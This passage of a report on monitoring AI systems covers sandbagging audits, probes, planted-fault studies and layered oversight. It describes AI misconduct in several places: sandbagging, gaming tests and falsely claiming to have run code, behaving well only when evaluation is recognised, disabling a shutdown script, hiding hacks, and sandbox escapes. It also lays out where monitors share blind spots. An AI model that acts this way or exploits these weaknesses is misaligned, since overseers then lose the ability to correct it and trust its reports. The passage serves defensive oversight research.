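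The team then had another 80 hours, and this time could train the models. It caught Cedar and cleared one harmless model but changed its mind about Oak, so it ended with two correct verdicts out of five. The table covers all ten methods. The researchers tried the sandbagging probes, the added noise and the SAE only after the game, when they knew the answers.

| Method | Evidence it uses | Result |
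|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts, by hand and with language models | Written reasoning, actions and answers | Nothing suspicious in Cedar, some signs in Oak, many false alarms |
| Prompts meant to raise scores | Answers | Raised some harmless models' scores more than Cedar's |
| Having the model write as the user | Text outside its usual role | Sandbagging models incriminated themselves no more than harmless ones |
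| Deception probes | Activations | Consistently high on Cedar, no use on Oak, false alarms on odd habits |
| Probes trained on sandbagging | Activations | About as useful as the deception probes |
| Adding random noise to the weights | Answers after the change | Best accuracy rose 9% on sandbagged tasks and 4% on others |
| SAE features | Features | Suspicious labels on both sandbagging models, but also on a normal one |
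| Training on one correct example of the task | Answers afterwards | Restored full performance in both, but improved some harmless models too |
| Training on an example of another task | Answers afterwards | Worked on Cedar but not on Oak |
| Training the model not to refuse requests | Answers afterwards | No improvement, and often lower scores |

The deception probes were arguably the best method in the first round, but the blue team barely used them because it couldn't tell whether they had learned to detect deception. This is another example of the tool-to-agent gap, with people in place of an agent. The team's distrust was reasonable, because such probes often respond to something other than deception. A better choice of harmless text would have helped with one model, whose raised scores disappeared when the researchers set the baseline with a larger and more varied collection.

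The SAE results show that feature labels can easily mislead. The most active feature in the original Llama 3.3 70B during these tests had a label about refusing unethical requests, although the model refused nothing. If the blue team had found that feature in a model it suspected, it could have taken the feature as evidence of sandbagging.

Training on a single correct example worked best. This method changes the model and then looks at its answers, rather than reading any of the five levels. It would also have exposed Oak by raising its score on the cybersecurity task by about 35 percentage points, but the blue team ran out of time to try it there. Oak had been holding back only 13 points, so the size of the rise isn't a good measure of how much a model is hiding. The training also raised one harmless model's score on hard science questions by 10 points, which kept the blue team wrongly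 suspicious of it.

The researchers conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and advise developers to train models on examples of the task before relying on a test. A developer who suspected that the leap-year agent could fix the function but wasn't trying could train a copy on one correct repair and see whether it then fixed similar bugs. The study had only one blue team and ten models, counting a practice game, which is too few to estimate how often any of these methods would work.

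### How the planting changes the result

These three studies use model organisms, so their value depends on whether a planted fault resembles one that arises by itself. Zhong and colleagues argue that failures on simple planted rules are still informative, because a tool that can't find those is unlikely to work in a real audit. But Sheshadri and colleagues worry that planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, because fine-tuning on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of a model.

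In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much the training method affects how well a tool works. They planted three harmless quirks in models of about 1 billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that a quirk appeared about equally often whichever method had planted it. Differences in how well a tool worked then had to come mainly from the training method.

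Activation oracles identified the quirk in 41.1% of trials on average. The researchers then trained new models only on the outputs of the first ones. These student models showed the quirks about as often as the originals, but the oracles' success rate fell to 16.3%. The rate was only 10.8% on models that had learned the quirk as part of their ordinary preference training, the set-up closest to how a quirk might arise by accident. The training method that made a quirk easiest to find depended on the quirk, the tool and the base model. SAEs gave so little usable signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

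The tools generally did better when they could compare a model with the version it came from, which helps to explain a newer result in favour of white-box tools. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares several methods on models that researchers had fine-tuned into broad misalignment. A simple reading of how the activations differed from the original model's did best on average, ahead of activation oracles and NLAs. Even the NLAs scored well above a black-box agent. Like the comparison of neurons before and after fine-tuning, reading activation differences requires an earlier version of the model without the fault.

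Planting a fault can also damage the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 of the *Pando* models that had learned no explanation. Their chat quality was 86% of the original Gemma's, and a judge could easily tell their reasoning from Gemma's. The researchers retrained them with a gentler method. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. This is a correlation, but it weakens the argument that a tool's failure on *Pando* predicts failure elsewhere, since damage may have made some of these models harder to read.

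Wang and colleagues also planted biases in a medical model, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients, and had an agent audit 163 versions of it. They trained the model only on answers, so any reasoning it wrote came from its earlier training. Black-box audits succeeded most where this reasoning mentioned the bias (correlation 0.79). Steering, SAE features and a refinement of the logit lens all helped the auditor with the racial bias. But for an age bias, steering lowered the auditor's average score by 0.21 on a five-point scale.

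*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* includes written reasoning, which the larger comparisons mostly leave out. The paper acknowledges that training a model directly to underperform removes its need to reason about when and how to do so. A real model that had to plan its sandbagging might write the plan down, so the failure of transcript reading in the game may be weak evidence of how well it would work on such a model. But a model could also learn to sandbag without planning, or adapt when someone tried to expose it.

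### Faults that nobody planted

Developers have few confirmed cases of hidden misbehaviour on which to compare methods. *White Box Control at UK AISI* reports that staff searched records of their past tests on many models and found some evaluation awareness and partial refusals, but no sandbagging. They looked only for overt signs, so the search can't rule out subtle sandbagging.

Anthropic tested its actual audit procedure, but again on models with planted faults. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and did not accuse either of the two harmless models. The sabotaging models had not been trained to conceal what they were doing, which makes them much easier to catch than Cedar.

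Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) went further in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* by testing a method on faults that had arisen on their own. Like the best method in the sandbagging game, it involves training the model. It is based on the idea that a model needs less training to show a behaviour openly if it already has a hidden tendency towards it.

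The auditor collects blatant examples of a suspected behaviour and trains the model on them twice, once with all the adjustable parameters and once with a small random fraction p. A judge then scores how strongly each version shows the behaviour, and the auditor computes

R = (score after training fraction p) / (score after training everything)

If full training brings the score to 50 and training 5% of the parameters brings it to 32, R is 32/50, or 0.64. The auditor repeats this with unrelated behaviours, or on models thought not to have the fault. The percentage of parameters trained matters because no model learns anything if it is too low, and every model does if it is too high.

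One of the natural faults resembles the leap-year agent's false report. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran, though ordinary test prompts did not reveal this. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the parameters, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both controls, lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench-style models, including one that hard-codes test cases, from the original Qwen3-14B, using examples related but not identical to each model's planted behaviour.

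An overseer could train a copy of the coding agent this way on examples of special-casing and compare the result with an earlier version of the agent. The overseer would already need to suspect special-casing, and some behaviours may be easier to learn than others. Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with simpler ones in a realistic audit. Other researchers had already used prompting to find both of the natural faults in the study, so it is unknown whether the method can find a fault that prompting would miss.

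## Choosing and combining levels for a given system

No level performed best in every comparison on shared models. The ranking changed with the fault, the way researchers had planted it and the quality of the tool, so an overseer has to choose based on the details of the system. No official procedure exists for making this choice, and the US standards agency NIST (2026) describes best practices and validated methods for monitoring deployed AI as "nascent". However, the evidence so far suggests which questions to ask, and in what order.

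### Six questions

1. What must the monitor catch? The primer from UK AISI mentions mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. A mistake or an unauthorised action usually leaves a trace in the log or the finished work. An unsanctioned strategy may not, because each step can look acceptable.
2. What access does the overseer have? A company that rents a model gets its tool calls and answers, and perhaps a summary of its reasoning. Probes, features and circuits all require the weights.
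3. Do labelled examples exist? A few hundred from the same agent are enough to train a useful probe. Without any, a language model can work from a written definition of the problem, and features can suggest what the problem might be.
4. How soon does the overseer need an answer? Blocking a command leaves seconds, while an audit can take weeks.
5. What does each check cost? This includes the time of the people who read the flagged cases, which can easily exceed the cost of the computation.
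6. What has the developer used in training? If training penalised suspicious reasoning, clean reasoning means little.

The question about access comes early because the answer rules out several levels for most customers. An overseer should ask the developer the question about training before building anything, because the answer can change a choice that seemed right in every other respect.

| What must be caught | Access, examples and time | Start with | Then add |
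|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful command | Tool calls; seconds | Actions | Written reasoning, if available |
| A false claim about finished work | The work itself; minutes | Results, by testing the work on new inputs | Written reasoning for work that fails |
| An intention to cheat or deceive | Raw reasoning that training has not penalised; minutes | Written reasoning | A probe trained on the agent's own runs |
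| A known problem in very heavy traffic | Weights and labelled runs; almost no computation per run | A probe on activations | Written reasoning for the runs the probe flags |
| An unknown fault | Weights but no examples; days or weeks | Answers to large batches of varied prompts | Features or NLA descriptions, as leads to test |
| The cause of one incident | Weights and a full log; days | The log and reasoning, then reruns with changed prompts | Activations compared with an honest run, then circuits |

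Features and circuits never come first in this table. They have produced good leads and explanations, but simpler methods have usually matched or beaten them in direct comparisons.

### A probe followed by a reasoning monitor

The row on heavy traffic combines two levels, and an example with invented figures illustrates why. Out of a million transcripts, 100 are bad. A probe runs on all million, with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. A reasoning monitor then reads only the transcripts the probe flagged, with 80% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate on those.

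| | Bad transcripts | Harmless transcripts | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| The probe flags | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| The reasoning monitor also flags | 72 | about 50 | 59% |

Reviewers would open about 122 transcripts, most of them bad. If the reasoning monitor read all the traffic without the probe, and its error rates stayed the same, it would catch 80 bad transcripts but also flag about 5,000 harmless ones, so under 2% of its flags would be correct. Adding the probe would miss eight of those 80 bad transcripts but remove about 99% of the false alarms. The reasoning monitor would also read 99% fewer transcripts, which at one cent each would reduce its cost from $10,000 to about $100.

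The share of flags that are right depends heavily on how common bad transcripts are. If only ten of the million transcripts were bad, the same two monitors would catch seven of them and raise the same 50 false alarms, so about one in eight flags would be right.

### When both monitors miss the same runs

The overseer might instead run the reasoning monitor on every transcript as a backup and review whatever either monitor flags. How well this works depends on whether the two monitors miss the same transcripts. The table shows how many of the 100 bad transcripts each arrangement catches if the probe misses 10 of them and the reasoning monitor misses 20.

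| Reviewers open a transcript if | Misses are unrelated | The probe's misses are all among the reasoning monitor's |
|---|---|---|
| Both monitors flag it | 72 | 80 |
| Either monitor flags it | 98 | 90 |

The reasoning monitor catches eight of the ten bad transcripts that the probe misses if the two monitors' misses are unrelated, but none if they are shared. When the misses are shared, using the reasoning monitor to read a million transcripts only adds false alarms. The two-stage arrangement catches slightly more when misses overlap, because the second monitor then misses fewer of the bad transcripts that the first one found. But ten bad transcripts now escape both monitors instead of two, and no way of combining the flags can catch them.

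Shared false alarms do more damage to the two-stage arrangement. If honest runs in which the agent merely mentions cheating tend to trigger both monitors, the reasoning monitor will have a higher false positive rate on transcripts the probe has flagged than on ordinary traffic. If that rate were 10% instead of 0.5%, the reasoning monitor would pass on about 1,000 harmless transcripts, and only 7% of its flags would be correct. The overseer should therefore test the reasoning monitor on transcripts the probe has flagged.

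Monitors can share blind spots. If the overseer labelled the probe's training examples with the reasoning monitor, the probe has learned to find what that monitor already finds. Two language models from the same family may accept the same excuse. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) note in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that developers often build monitors from their own internal models, and want independent evaluators to check whether those monitors are trustworthy.

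A random sample of unflagged traffic would rarely expose a shared blind spot. The probe leaves about 990,000 transcripts unflagged, ten of them bad, so a sample of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of including one. It works better to test the monitors on runs with a planted fault. If a probe misses 20 of 200 such runs and a reasoning monitor misses 40, about four runs should be missed by both if their errors are unrelated. If both miss the same 15 runs, they share a weakness, and the overseer can read those runs to find out what it is.

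Little is known about how large such overlaps are in practice. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), the study for which UK AISI interviewed 25 experts, examines how today's oversight methods may erode. In a post about the study, Taylor asks researchers to investigate which monitoring methods are likely to fail together.

### Keeping some evidence out of training

A developer who catches the leap-year agent special-casing tests will want to train it to stop. If the developer penalises whatever a reasoning monitor flags, the agent may learn to hide its hacks, as Anwar and colleagues' Qwen model did, so fewer flags would be weak evidence that it had stopped. Running its patches on new dates that weren't used in training would show whether it had.

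Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers keep the most informative and fragile kinds of evidence out of training and use them as independent checks. They add that this evidence should be unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the evidence used in training. If training uses a reasoning monitor, a second one would be a poor check, because an agent that stops mentioning its hacks escapes both. Test results or a probe would be better, though a probe is not fully independent because training changes the activations it reads.

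A check can also lose its value without producing a training reward. Suppose 30% of a developer's training runs produce a good model, 60% produce a bad model that the held-out check detects, and 10% produce a bad model that it misses. A developer who trains once has a 10% chance of ending up with an undetected bad model. One who discards every detected model and retrains until a model passes has a 25% chance, because 10 of every 40 models that pass are bad. The developer should still discard the models that fail, but a pass after many attempts is weaker evidence than the developer may think, unless the developer addressed the cause of the fault between attempts.

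Holding evidence back has drawbacks. According to the website Frontier Voices, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in October 2025 that the company keeps part of its models' reasoning free from supervision so that it stays representative of what the models believe. ChatGPT shows users only a summary, because feedback from users who saw the full text could shape the reasoning. Pachocki called the approach "somewhat fragile". It also prevents customers from monitoring the raw reasoning.

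The main objection to holding written reasoning out of training is that developers would give up a way to make models more open. Training can reward honesty or informative reasoning, as Anwar and colleagues did, and many of the experts interviewed for *Loss of Oversight* thought that, with enough effort, such training could become a central part of oversight. Holding written reasoning out also doesn't stop models from learning to do more of their reasoning in their activations. However, the experts disagreed about whether honesty learned in training would carry over to real use, since a model might behave honestly only to satisfy the training. Checking whether it carries over in a particular model requires evidence that the honesty training never used. A developer can reasonably train on one kind of evidence and reserve another kind, which fails for different reasons, for checking.

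### Several imperfect layers

One reason to combine methods is that no single one looks likely to become reliable enough. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda (2025) gives up an earlier belief that interpretability was the realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. Interpretability tools miss things, and nobody knows how much of a model one would have to understand to rule out deception. In a reply to a reader, Nanda says it would be shocking if probes gave more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar cases in new generations of models. But Nanda thinks black-box methods have equally serious flaws. An overseer should therefore aim to raise the chance of catching a deceptive model, and even a weak signal helps if its errors differ from the other methods' errors.

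Nanda's team at Google DeepMind applied similar reasoning to its own research in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team recommends trying prompting, reading the model's reasoning, steering and probes before more elaborate methods. It suggests reserving SAEs for discovery and building a dataset when researchers already know what they are looking for.

Layered monitoring can be very reliable, but its main weakness is that a single cause can defeat every layer. Nanda suggests, loosely, that high reliability might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Three layers that each miss 10% of attempts would reach that figure if their misses were independent, since 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. But if a common cause defeats all three layers in 2% of attempts, and they miss independently in the rest, about 2.1% of attempts get through, which is 21 times as many. A fourth layer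 like these would reduce this only to 2.0%. Once the layers are reasonably good, the overseer gains more by finding the common cause than by adding another layer.

Evaluation awareness is one such cause. A model that recognises a test and behaves well gives an action monitor nothing to flag, and it may have no deceptive plan for a reasoning monitor or a probe to find. Every monitor then passes the model, and these results may be correct for the test but reveal little about how the model behaves in real use.

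Another cause is the use of AI systems to help build the safeguards. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its models cannot scheme successfully. The reviewers object that if AI systems contribute to the monitors, evaluators and logging systems that later oversee AI, a scheming model could attack the oversight itself. The reviewers also expect people to trust AI more over time and check it less, which would weaken every layer that ends with a human reviewer.

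These objections are a reason to choose layers that fail for different reasons. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* lists safety training, behavioural testing, code review by agents and chain-of-thought monitoring among the company's layers. Behavioural testing and chain-of-thought monitoring can both fail if the model knows that it is being watched. Code review is less vulnerable to this because a flaw is present in the code regardless of what the model knew when writing it, but the reviewing agent may still miss the flaw.

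### Watching the coding agent every day

A company that rents the leap-year agent needs an action monitor to approve or block dangerous commands before they run. It can catch special-cased patches later, by testing each patch on new inputs before it enters the project.

If the supplier provides the raw reasoning, a monitor can read that too. Suppose the agent completes 2,000 runs a day and special-cases in 20 of them. The reasoning monitor from the earlier example would catch 16 and raise about ten false alarms, few enough alerts for one reviewer to handle. Screening runs with a probe first would save little money at this volume and miss one or two of the 16. Probes make more sense for the supplier, which has the weights and far more traffic.

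UK AISI built a monitor for a similar problem, models cheating in its evaluations. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, then ran it on examples of cheating that staff had identified by hand to estimate how many cases it missed. It treats the resulting counts as lower bounds. In one case, a cyber test was impossible to solve because of a configuration error, and the model tried to break into the institute's evaluation systems by running code on an outside service. The attempt triggered a security alert. Conventional security tools are a good extra layer because an agent's plausible excuses don't affect them.

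A monitor also has to cover all the agent's work. monika_j and Hobbhahn would first test the claim that a developer's monitors run everywhere the developer uses its agents internally. If a fifth of the coding agent's runs start from a script that bypasses the monitor, overall recall falls from 80% to 64%.

### Auditing a model before release

An auditor doesn't know what, if anything, is wrong with the model and has no labelled examples, but does have time. Auditors on the developer's staff also have the model's weights. The best way to start is to run large batches of varied prompts, read the model's reasoning, and compare the model with some harmless ones.

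Monitoring internals becomes important when the model may be recognising the tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes such a case with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests fell unexpectedly to 0%. It had become much better at recognising evaluations and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic's interpretability researchers found a direction in the activations for evaluation awareness and subtracted it, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

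That result shows that a score of zero on the tests could not be trusted. It doesn't establish the rate of bad behaviour in real use, which could be higher than the rate measured under steering because the steering only partly removed the awareness, or lower because changing a model's activations can itself cause bad behaviour. An auditor can check for this side effect by adding random directions of the same size. In this case, SAE features did no better than the ordinary steering direction.

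An outside auditor who can only send prompts can't run the steering experiment, but could make the tests look more like real work or ask the developer to run the experiment and share the transcripts.

A good audit also needs evidence that doesn't come from testing the finished model. In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), Apollo Research sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make about models that might subvert their developers:

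- Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
- Strong evaluations suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it while the developer was using it internally.
- The developer would detect subversive reasoning.

The first claim requires records of training, and the third requires logs from monitors that covered all internal use. An interpretability result could help support the second and fourth, but circuit tracing would not show what a reward function had encouraged.

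### Investigating an incident

After an incident, an investigator wants to know why it happened, because a confused model and a disobedient one need different fixes. The Google DeepMind team had this question about Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team gave the model a series of maths problems in a computer terminal and told it that it would be shut down before finishing them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script in the terminal, even after being told "please let us shut you down".

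White-box tools would have taken a lot of resources to run on such a large model, so the researchers began by reading its reasoning. Gemini appeared confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. The researchers tested this explanation by stating in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority. The model then allowed the shutdown every time, and they stopped investigating. The result strongly supports confusion as the cause, though a model with some preference for staying on might also have obeyed such a clear instruction. Further tests would be worthwhile if the same behaviour appeared where the instructions did not conflict.

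For the leap-year agent, the equivalent is to read its reasoning and rerun it with a changed test file before turning to its activations.

All of this requires good records. Taylor and colleagues recommend keeping logs detailed enough to reproduce worrying behaviour. For a coding agent, that means recording the exact model version, the full prompt, the state of the project and every tool result. A developer that has deleted the old model can't rerun the incident, even with complete logs.

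An organisation can make some repairs before it can explain what went wrong. After its agents attacked real people during the cyber test in July, UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it then tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests.

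### How the choice may shift

The table at the start of this procedure is based on models whose reasoning people can still read and partly trust. In May 2026, Taylor's personal view was that oversight was "Not great, not terrible", since people could usually catch models that deliberately did bad things. *Loss of Oversight* gives a less favourable outlook, identifying more than twenty ways current methods could degrade. It calls written reasoning the most informative evidence but says it is under significant pressure, and it considers monitoring actions a minimum that is not enough alone. White-box methods are a promising backstop but too immature to make up for losses elsewhere.

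If reasoning becomes less informative, the row on intentions will change first. An overseer would have to rely more on test results, limits on what an agent can do, and probes. Monitoring actions may work better against complicated attacks than simple ones. 凤凰网科技 reports that in UK AISI's simulated sandbox, the action-only monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complex operations. The newest model tested, codenamed DERWENT, escaped undetected in 32% of the attempts it carried out, compared with 45% for Claude Mythos 5.2, so newer models do not always escape undetected more often.

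Other changes could remove evidence that overseers now take for granted. Agents currently store memories and exchange messages as text. If they used lists of numbers instead, an overseer would need white-box tools to read them. If a model's weights kept changing between sessions, a probe trained one week might be out of date the next, and anyone investigating an incident would need a saved copy of the weights from that time.

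AISI warns that such pressures could compound, and that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on. Overseers can guard against this by recording what each monitor relies on and retesting the monitor whenever the model changes. For the coding agent, they might rerun the same 200 planted cases, add new ones in case the old ones have entered the training data, and decide in advance how far recall must fall before they stop relying on the reasoning. Until they run those tests, they should not assume that the 80% recall measured last month applies to the current model.
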